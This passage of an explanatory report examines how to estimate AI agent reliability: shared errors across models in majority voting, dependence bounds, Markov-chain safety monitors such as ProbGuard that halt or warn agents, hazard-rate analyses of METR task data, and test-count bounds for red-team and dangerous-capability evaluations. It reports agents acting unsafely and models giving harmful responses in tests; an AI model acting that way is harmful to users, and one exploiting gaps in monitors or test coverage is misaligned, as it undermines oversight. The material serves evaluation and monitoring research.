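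One of the smaller experiments included a negative control, a comparison in which nothing should change. Three workers voted, and only one changed model between conditions. The other two always ran Mistral Small, so the dependence between them should have stayed the same, and none of 15 comparisons showed a significant change. These comparisons used five statistics on the same three pairs of conditions, so they amount to far fewer than 15 separate tests. Still, the results make it less likely that something else, such as a change in the mix of missions, caused the differences in the voting experiment.

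Other measurements from 2026 also show that models from different vendors share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. With the same individual scores and independent errors, the vote would have scored about 0.98. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one was right. Models of similar ability gave the most similar answers, rather than models from the same company.

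Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a lower correlation may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates q₁ and q₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

One study tested 15 open-weight models with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

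The formula explains this. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, so 9.8% of false claims pass both. If a developer replaces one of them with a model from another family, the correlation may fall to 0.26. But if the new model accepts 25% of false claims, 9.5% still pass both, because its lower accuracy cancels almost all the benefit of the lower correlation.

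Measuring co-failure normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this by presenting two models with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The method misses cases in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

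### Bounds that do not assume independence

One repair is to assume nothing about how failures coincide. The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, use only the separate success rates. The chance that all m agents succeed is at most the smallest of these rates, and at least

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ − (m − 1),

or zero if this is negative. The earlier range of 0.80 to 0.99 for a 20-step refund came from these bounds.

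These bounds hold for every pattern of dependence, but they are often too weak to use. With four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the lower bound on the probability that all four succeed is zero. For a redundant pair, the worst case is that the other agent fails whenever the better one does. The bound on joint failure is then the better agent's own failure rate, so it shows no benefit from adding the other agent.

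Another repair is to fit a model of the dependence to data. A common choice is the Gaussian one-factor copula. Each agent has a hidden score, made up of a factor common to all agents and a part of its own, and succeeds if the score is high enough. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, fitted a more flexible version to 174,384 votes by 28 language models on whether claims, solutions and programs were correct. They estimated it on half of the items and predicted the loss from various committees' mistakes on the other half. The predictions explained 96.7% of the variation in loss (R²), compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independence.

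The one-factor model also shows why adding voters stops helping. In a very large committee the individual parts cancel out, so only the common factor can make the majority wrong. If each voter is right with probability a and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the majority is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. With a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, close to the average that Li and Hai measured between open-weight models of different families, even an unlimited committee is wrong about 14% of the time. A single voter is wrong 20% of the time. For repeated runs of one model the median correlation was 1.00, and a vote among three of them gained almost nothing.

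A dependence model that predicts well on average can still fail as a guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed an example with three agents that each succeed on 60% of missions, while each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. A Gaussian copula fitted to these figures implies that all three succeed together on 39.2%, but the same figures allow a rate as low as 33.0%. Within the 60% of missions on which the first agent succeeds, the second and third agents each succeed on missions that make up 46.5% of the total, so all three must succeed together on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33.0% of missions.

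The researchers simulated missions from this worst case. They fitted the copula to each simulated dataset and calculated a lower bound that should have been below the true value in 95% of repetitions. The bound was below the true value in 36% of repetitions with 250 missions, and in 1% with 2,000 missions. More data made the guarantee worse because the fitted value settles at 39.2%, which is too high, while the safety margin around it shrinks. When the simulated data came from a Gaussian copula, the bound held in 94% to 96% of repetitions.

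They chose the distribution because the copula would give wrong results for it. The simulation shows that measurements of single agents and pairs alone cannot rule out such a distribution, but it does not show how often real agents behave this way.

Their own method searches every pattern of dependence that fits the measurements. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 combinations, and the measured success rates of single agents, pairs and trios limit how probable each combination can be. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, then finds the lowest probability of all four succeeding that is consistent with those limits. Because the measurements are uncertain, each rate can vary within a confidence interval. The intervals are wide enough that all of them should contain the true rates at once at least 95% of the time.

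The researchers applied this to four workers running Mistral Small on 717 missions. With rates for single agents and pairs, the program certified that all four succeed on at least 24.55% of missions. Adding the rates for trios raised this lower bound to 41.16%. All four actually succeeded on 53.28%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited number of missions, because without sampling error the rates for trios would put the rate for all four between 52.7% and 53.4%.

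A simpler method is better for these data. All four agents worked on the same missions, so one can count how often all four succeeded and calculate an ordinary 95% lower bound, which is about 50%. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend this whenever a company has run the complete system. The linear program is useful when the company has only tested parts of the system together. The program becomes impractical for large systems because each additional agent doubles the number of combinations.

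Both methods still assume that the missions are i.i.d. The researchers tested this by checking whether failures clustered in time, and found a correlation of at most 0.055 between consecutive missions. At worst, this made their confidence intervals about 7% too narrow. When they assumed considerably stronger clustering than they had found, the certified floors fell by at most 2.7 percentage points.

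This is good evidence about the experiment, but random generators produced the missions and the whole campaign took about four hours. A shop's requests can arrive in waves, for example after a faulty delivery, and their mix can change over months. The researchers limit each certificate to the mix of missions, model versions and system layout they tested, so upgrading a model invalidates it.

### A million steps without an error

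Voting can still work extremely well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made all of them correctly with GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model that gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong.

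The system gives each move to a fresh call of the language model and collects votes until one answer leads every other by k. To see how reliable this is, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and swap the right and wrong votes. In the new sequence the wrong answer wins, and the sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), and the chance of getting all s steps right is

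(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million steps, and a million steps all succeed with probability 0.99. Raising k, the required lead in votes, by one makes errors 99 times rarer, so k has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step. Suppose that ten of the million steps are misleading, so that p is 0.4 there. The right answer then wins each of these steps with probability 0.165 and all ten with probability about 10⁻⁸, even though the average accuracy of a single vote falls only from 0.99 to 0.989994. Requiring a larger lead makes this worse, because the wrong answer is more common at these steps. At k = 10, the right answer would win each of them only 1.7% of the time.

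Meyerson and colleagues designed the system to reduce this risk. Each call receives only the current position, the previous move and the procedure to follow, so a long record of earlier reasoning does not influence it. The system also discards replies longer than 750 tokens (units of text, often parts of words) or in the wrong format, because such replies often come from a model whose reasoning has gone wrong. Without these filters, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. The filters removed some of these double errors.

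In a pilot test, the model answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. This is good evidence that most errors were random and not tied to particular steps. But a sample of that size would miss all ten misleading steps in the example about nine times out of ten.

In the full run, which used k = 3, step 10,241 came close to being misleading and needed 18 votes. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and several replies mistook the first disk in a list for the top one, so they moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. These replies wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the system split their votes between two answers. The right answer won, and further samples confirmed that it was the most common one.

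For harder tasks, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, to make the same misreading less likely to recur. A long vote at least draws attention to a difficult step. But if the model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, that answer usually wins clearly after three or four replies, and only someone who knows the correct move will notice the error.

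## Markov chains and constant failure rates: premises about time

The voting formula for the million-step puzzle assumes that every step has the same accuracy, as the refund calculation did. Calculating reliability for long tasks usually requires a premise of this kind. Some calculations assume the Markov property, which means that the agent's next move depends only on its current state. Others assume that the agent's failure rate stays constant throughout the task. Researchers have tried to check both premises against records of agents at work, but some of the most widely used records cannot show whether the premises hold.

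### From recorded runs to a probability of staying safe

A Markov chain is a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns such a chain from an agent's traces, the step-by-step records of its runs, and uses it to warn of accidents in advance. One example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

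An expert first writes predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the situation, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the absence has reached ten minutes". Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so three predicates give at most eight states. A program then counts the transitions between states in the traces. In the example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 17%. The program also adds one imaginary observation of every transition that the expert considers possible (Laplace smoothing), because a transition missing from the traces may still happen.

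Next, a model checker computes the probability of staying safe from each state. Suppose that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on finishes cooking with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2. Once away, it comes back with probability 0.9 and stays away too long with probability 0.1. The risk of an accident then satisfies two equations:

risk(away) = 0.1 + 0.9 × risk(kitchen),

risk(kitchen) = 0.2 × risk(away).

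The solution is a risk of 0.122 when the agent is outside the kitchen and 0.024 when it is inside, so the probability of staying safe is 0.878 outside and 0.976 inside. If the user has set a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard intervenes as soon as the agent leaves the kitchen. It either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

### The chain that the sample-size bound assumes

Wang and colleagues also give a bound on the number of traces needed. With that many traces, the probability of staying safe in the learned chain is, with 95% confidence, within 0.1 of the probability in the "ground-truth" chain. The ground-truth chain has the same abstract states as the learned one, and the theorem assumes that the agent follows it. The bound therefore compares one Markov chain with another, and they state that it does not cover "misspecification caused by an inadequate abstraction".

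More traces do not help with that problem. Suppose the household agent always returns in the ninth minute, and the program records its state once a minute. Of every nine transitions out of "away", eight lead to "still away" and one leads back to the kitchen, so the learned probability of returning is 1/9 per minute, however many traces are used. That is the correct average, but a chain with this probability implies that the agent is still away after ten minutes in (8/9)¹⁰, or 31%, of its absences, when this never happens.

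The expert could add a timer to the state. Wang and colleagues do something similar for traffic rules with a deadline by running a countdown alongside the chain, which makes the predicted risk rise as the deadline approaches. However, the countdown does not affect the learned transitions. In the model, a car that has waited at a green light for nine seconds is as likely to move off in the next instant as one that has waited for one second.

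None of the experiments used as many traces as the bound requires. Wang and colleagues deliberately used only 30 per scenario. The household tasks would have needed between 530 and about 100,000. The driving scenarios would have needed between 185 and 1,016 for a weaker version of the guarantee. The stronger version is impractical for driving because small errors accumulate. The driving software updates its state ten times a second, so an error of 0.0001 in the chance of a collision per update grows to about ten percentage points in 100 seconds.

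### How much of the past a state has to hold

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, define the state as everything the agent retains from one step to the next, including its goals, summaries, code and files. If the language model receives nothing else, its next output can depend only on that state, so the Markov property holds almost by definition. But such states rarely recur. One of their agents, which searched for mathematical formulas, made 50,228 moves between 7,484 states. These moves included 21,697 different transitions, so each transition occurred 2.3 times on average, which is too few to estimate most of the probabilities well. For an agent whose state includes a whole conversation with a customer, almost every state would be new.

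At the other extreme, *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the agent's last action. This gave between 7 and 43 states in twelve public collections of traces, from software repair to customer service. Knowing the last action reduced uncertainty (entropy) about the next one by 51% to 68%, so a chain with this little memory captures much of what agents do. The remaining uncertainty may be due to chance, to earlier steps or to both, and the figure does not separate them.

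Cho and colleagues prove a guarantee that does not need the Markov property, because it only concerns which actions can follow which. For the coding agent SWE-agent, 693 traces are enough to observe all 51 transitions with 95% probability, provided each occurs in at least 1% of traces. The guarantee assumes that the traces are i.i.d., which Cho and colleagues describe as an approximation. In their measurements, dependence between traces raised the number needed by about 11% on average. A list of possible transitions helps spot behaviour that has never occurred before, but it does not give the probability of an accident.

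A list of actions leaves out parts of an agent's history, such as its past mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked language models to keep a running total. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its value in a dictionary in the prompt, and added that value to the total. The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the researchers scored only whether it had updated the previous total correctly. Larger models were no less susceptible to this effect.

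Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. So in this task, a state such as "adding the next number" does not have the Markov property, and the error rate is not constant. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

### Early warnings and false alarms

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car whose software, Apollo, contains no language model. In seven scenarios, the monitor warned of every violation in advance. With the threshold at 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios, with three of the seven under a second. The longest reported warning time, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. A monitor that raises an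 alarm on every drive will do so before any violation, so this figure is not evidence that the chain predicts anything.

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, it acted unsafely in 40.6% of tasks and completed 59.4%. When ProbGuard halted it at a threshold of 0.9, only 2.6% of tasks were unsafe, but the agent completed just 10.4%. Halting runs at random until only 10.4% of tasks were completed would have left about 7% unsafe, so the chain identifies dangerous runs better than chance. Adding a warning to the prompt worked better than halting, with 14.1% of tasks unsafe and 47.7% completed.

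The warning, however, can make the chain inaccurate. Wang and colleagues collected the traces before deployment and did not update the chain while the monitor was running. If the monitor halts the agent at the first alarm, the chain only has to describe the agent up to that moment. If the monitor issues a warning and lets the agent continue, the next prediction is still based on how the agent behaves without warnings. The warning is meant to change that behaviour, so the old transition probabilities should no longer hold. The predicted risk is too high if the agent heeds the warning and too low if the warning confuses it, for example by making it drop one job halfway to attend to another.

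Engineers could learn a second chain from traces recorded with the monitor on, but it would hold only for the threshold they had used, because a stricter monitor issues warnings at different times. The 14.1% figure doesn't have this limitation because it comes from counting what happened in monitored runs. It is evidence that the monitor is useful in practice, but it doesn't support the theorem.

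### Testing for a longer memory

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, treat the Markov property as a hypothesis to check against traces. Their program, TraceToChain, groups similar steps into states, estimates the transition probabilities and adds two final states, success and failure. The resulting chain gives the probability of success within any number of steps. A company could use it to estimate how much more often a refund agent would succeed if allowed more steps, without testing the agent again. But the program accepts the chain only if it passes two tests.

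The first test compares it with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. The second-order chain will almost always fit the data better, because it includes the simpler chain as a special case. The test therefore uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which charges for every additional parameter. The simpler chain wins if

2 × (additional parameters) − 2 × (gain in log-likelihood)

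is positive. With five states plus success and failure, the second-order chain has 120 additional parameters, so it wins only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120. With few traces, a real dependence on the previous state can easily remain below that.

The second test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the distribution of the number of steps in successful runs with the distribution the chain predicts. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The two tests detect different faults. When Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of traces from a second-order chain, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test accepted the first-order chain for all 15, but the AIC rejected it for all 15.

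Their main experiment imitates seven agent frameworks, including ReAct and AutoGPT. For each framework, they generated 400 traces, fitted the chain to half of them and tested it on the other half. All seven chains passed. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps differed from the observed one by at most 5.3 percentage points, and the smallest p-value in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests was 0.78, above the program's 0.05 threshold for rejecting a chain.

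These traces came from a simulated Markov chain with some noise added, so the premise was true from the start. The experiment shows that the program can recover a chain where one exists but, as Tran-Truong and Le point out, not that real agents behave like one. They have not yet tried the program on traces from SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, or τ-bench, where they serve simulated customers, because it first needs a consistent description of each step in those traces.

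Real traces can pass both tests even if the chain describes the agent poorly. The AIC comparison checks only whether one additional step of memory improves the model, so it can miss an instruction that the agent read thirty steps ago and that determines its next action without affecting the last two states. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the times at which runs succeed, so the chain could still be badly wrong about how often they pass through a dangerous state. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a mismatch between the data and the chain, and tests on a small set of traces seldom detect one.

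The second-order comparison can hardly detect one form of memory. The refund calculation has a single working state, "no error so far", and the state before it must have been the same, so adding the previous state to the description provides no new information. However, the number of steps without an error is informative. An agent that has worked for fifteen steps without a mistake is probably handling an easy refund, so its chance of an error at the next step is lower than average.

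### A half-life for agents

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until something fails, the hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment given success so far. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents have a constant hazard rate. He used data from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks of different lengths, mostly in software engineering. METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time as the agent's 50% horizon.

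Under a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks, and doubling the length again squares the success rate again. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His suggested explanation was that a long task is a series of subtasks, and an agent that fails any one of them rarely recovers.

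In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up this hypothesis. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, for which the success rate at length t is

exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where s sets the scale and the shape k describes how the hazard rate changes. It is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates were below 1 for every language model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

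The difference matters most at high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a 99% horizon of 52 seconds if k is 1, and 3 seconds if k is 0.6. The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord advises treating 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

### A falling failure rate in which no task changes

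Suppose that half of an agent's tasks fail with a 0.1% chance at every step and the other half with a 10% chance. At the first step the average rate is 5.05%. Someone who takes this as a constant rate will predict that 0.9495¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of runs reach step 100 without failing. The true figure is

½ × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + ½ × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45.

The prediction is too low by a factor of about 80, even though each task's failure rate stays constant. Hard tasks fail early, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the remaining runs. The failure rate among these runs falls to 2.7% at step 11 and 0.15% at step 51. Someone who saw only these figures would think the agent improved during a run.

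Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves how far it reaches. METR's log-logistic curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. If β is at most 1, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can produce exactly this curve.

Zhao then lets the hazard rate change within tasks. A task of length t succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ), where Z is the task's difficulty and k again describes how the rate changes. For every k ≥ β, some spread of difficulties produces the same curve. A curve with β = 0.8 therefore fits agents whose hazard rate falls during a task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). Data from more tasks cannot distinguish these cases if each task is run only once. Weibull curves have the same ambiguity. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard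 rates and widely varying difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape parameter was 0.53, even lower than the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

### Two runs of the same task

Repeating each task supplies the missing information, because two runs of one task share its difficulty. If the runs are independent once the task is fixed, both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ). Doubling the exponent has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times longer, so

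P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

If the hazard rate is constant within each task, two runs of a task both succeed as often as one run succeeds on a task twice as long. In the mixture, two 100-step runs of the same task both succeed with probability 0.41, the same as a single 200-step run. If instead all tasks were equally hard and the failure rate fell within each one, two runs would both reach step 100 with probability 0.45², or about 0.20.

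METR had run most tasks several times, so Zhao could apply the formula to two releases of its data, with 170 and 228 tasks. In more than 600 overlapping analyses, no 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1. The data therefore do not support a hazard rate that declines within tasks, though they do not refute it. The most capable agents showed signs of a rising rate. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault, the interval lay entirely above 1 for all five such agents in the older release and for three of five in the newer one. These signs are fragile, because when Zhao restricted the analysis of the newer release to tasks that people had been timed on, none of ten agents had such an interval.

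Interpreting k as a change within a task also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Under this assumption, the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard for the agent as a one-hour task. METR's data cannot confirm this because they record only whether the agent completed each task. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. The data would be the same whether 80% or only 60% of runs on the two-hour tasks were still correct after an hour. Zhao proves that no statistical method can tell these possibilities apart using such data, unless the success rates themselves rule out the assumption, for example by being higher for longer tasks.

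### The same steps inside a longer task

The remedy is to run the same task instance at two lengths and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. Zhao did this with a chain of small calculations. The language model receives a starting number and two lists, multiplies the number by the next entry in the first list, adds the next entry in the second, and repeats with the result. The first 24 steps of a 48-step task are identical to the 24-step task, so any difference in accuracy on those steps comes from their being part of a longer task.

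Each of the four preregistered experiments used 100 new instances, with eight runs per instance at each length. Both language models reason before answering. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals, where accuracy is the percentage of runs that got all the shared steps right.

| Experiment | Language model | Lengths | Shared steps | Loss in the longer task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
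| First | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 24 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Second, more random output | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 24 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Second, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 24 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Third | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 24 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Fourth | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 48 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. With the recommended settings, most of Qwen's additional errors in the longer task came towards the end of those 24 steps. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task stopped at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued.

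Most of the effect on Qwen came from the longer lists in the prompt. In the third experiment, Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for only 24 results. The longer lists lowered the score by 11.5 points, and asking for all 48 results lowered it by another 1.3, which is within the statistical error. An instruction about where to stop seemed to help slightly, which is why the total loss is only 9.5 points. The long lists added only 144 tokens, much less text than usually causes trouble. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more results also had a clear effect.

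The experiments also allow a test within single runs that does not need the prefix assumption. If the average hazard rate does not rise, the probability of getting 48 steps right is at least the square of the probability of getting 24 right. On Qwen's 48-step tasks, the measured probability was 50 to 63 percentage points below that minimum, and on gpt-oss-20b's 96-step tasks it was 13 points below the corresponding minimum. So for at least some instances, the hazard rate rose during the run. When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the rate fell again, and Qwen failed about as rarely as on the first 24 steps of a short task. MAKER's practice of giving each move to a fresh call would have the same advantage, but restarting works only if someone or something can verify the intermediate result.

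The experiments used two fairly small open-weight models doing arithmetic without tools, and Zhao does not claim that METR's tasks behave the same way. But they show that the prefix assumption can fail, and that when it does, data from completed tasks make the hazard rate appear to rise more steeply than it does within any run. In the second experiment, with the recommended settings, data from completed tasks gave a k of 7.45, while checkpoints within the 48-step runs gave 4.20. The same effect could explain the signs of a rising rate in METR's data.

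For the refund shop, a constant-rate forecast for long refunds is too pessimistic when requests are a mix of easy and hard, and too optimistic when steps get harder in long refunds. These errors can cancel out at the lengths the shop has tested but not at longer ones. To measure them, the engineers could run each test refund several times and record whether the agent has found the right order by a given step, for example step 5. They could then add more items to the same request and check whether the agent still finds the order as often.

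## What a bound from testing covers

The shop's engineers can also calculate an upper bound on the failure rate without modeling the agent's steps. They run the agent on a sample of whole refunds and calculate the bound from the number that fail. This requires neither the Markov property nor a constant failure rate within a task. But the tests have to be i.i.d., and the bound applies to later requests only if they come from the same distribution as the tests.

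### The bound from n clean tests

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on a request. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the agent passes 299 tests in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so 299 clean tests support the claim, at 95% confidence, that p is below 1%. For any n, the bound is the value of p at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

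p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean tests, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. The approximation 3/n is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial had. The 0.05 in the formula changes with the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests controllers trained by reinforcement learning and needs 45 clean runs for a bound of 5% at 90% confidence.

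The 95% describes the method, not the particular agent. Among agents with a failure rate of exactly 1%, about one in twenty would pass all 299 tests, and agents with lower rates would pass more often. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model which responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. That result would support an upper bound of 0.57% on the model's failure rate.

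Tests are often correlated. If engineers write 25 variants of each request, the agent tends to get all the variants right or all of them wrong. The earlier formula for correlated voters also applies here. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group of 25, 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, so the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

A bound also depends on what counts as one test. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.3% and 3.1%. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur points out that nobody can therefore calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

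Testers also have to convert a bound for one attempt into a bound for many. In tests of dangerous capabilities, they want to rule out the agent's success. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a harmful task with four stages. Testers start the agent ten times at each stage, and it fails all 40 times. At 97.5% confidence, these results are still consistent with a success rate of 8.8% at every stage. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, its chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent never does better at a stage in deployment than it did in the test, which the test does not check.

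### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation requires some systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. With a constant failure rate, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish reliability at this level. A changing failure rate would make testing even harder, because engineers would have to test each part of the flight separately.

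They also examined two ways around the problem. Engineers can extrapolate from the faults they have already found and repaired, but for one program the last necessary repair would have taken some 340,000 years of testing. They can also run several versions of the program and multiply the failure rates, but then they have to show that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million. If the failures were independent, the two would fail together only once in 10 billion hours, but a century of testing would probably show no joint failure in either case.

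Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what the observer believed beforehand. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without a failure should assign probability t/(t + s) to the system surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another 1,000 is one half. Anyone who claims a much higher probability is relying mostly on prior belief, which needs separate evidence.

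These limits depend on the system. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers' claims that they had set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made very large simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test environment and the method of judging the results.

A company can test its refund agent on three million simulated refunds in parallel, but a person who spent two minutes checking each one would need 100,000 hours. If an automatic checker misses half of the failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles from one in a million to two in a million. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, the test gives no bound on how often that kind occurs.

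### Stopping when the results look good

The 3/n bound does not hold if testers restart the count after a failure. A tester who keeps restarting will eventually see 299 clean tests in a row at any failure rate below 100%. At a failure rate of 1%, this takes about 1,900 tests on average.

Statisticians have a method that lets testers watch the results, choose the next test accordingly and stop at will. Suppose the shop claims that its agent fails on at most 10% of any kind of request, and an auditor suspects that it fails on 30% of partial refunds. The auditor starts with €1 of imaginary money and tests one partial refund at a time. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the true failure rate is 10%, the average factor is

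0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1,

and if the rate is lower, so is the average factor. So if the shop's claim is true, the auditor cannot expect to gain money, whatever the rule for stopping. An amount whose expected value is at most 1 under the claim is called an e-value.

Suppose the auditor stops on reaching €20. If the claim is true, the expected amount is still at most €1, so the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. An auditor who reaches €20 can therefore reject the claim at the 5% level, however often they looked at the results. If the agent actually fails on 30% of partial refunds, reaching €20 takes roughly 20 tests.

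The bound from 299 clean tests is a special case. The auditor starts with €1, bets against the claim that the failure rate is at least 1%, and stakes all the money on each test succeeding. Each success multiplies the money by 1/0.99, so the auditor has €20.19 after 299 successes, but loses everything at the first failure. A tester who restarts the count after a failure is adding a new euro each time without recording it.

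In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) have the auditor bet against two opposite claims. The first is that the AI system reaches a target accuracy on every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total. If the auditor wins this bet, the system fails the audit. The second is that the auditor's search will settle on a failing group within m tests. If the auditor wins this bet, the system passes. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the auditor has run all m tests, because the search could still succeed.

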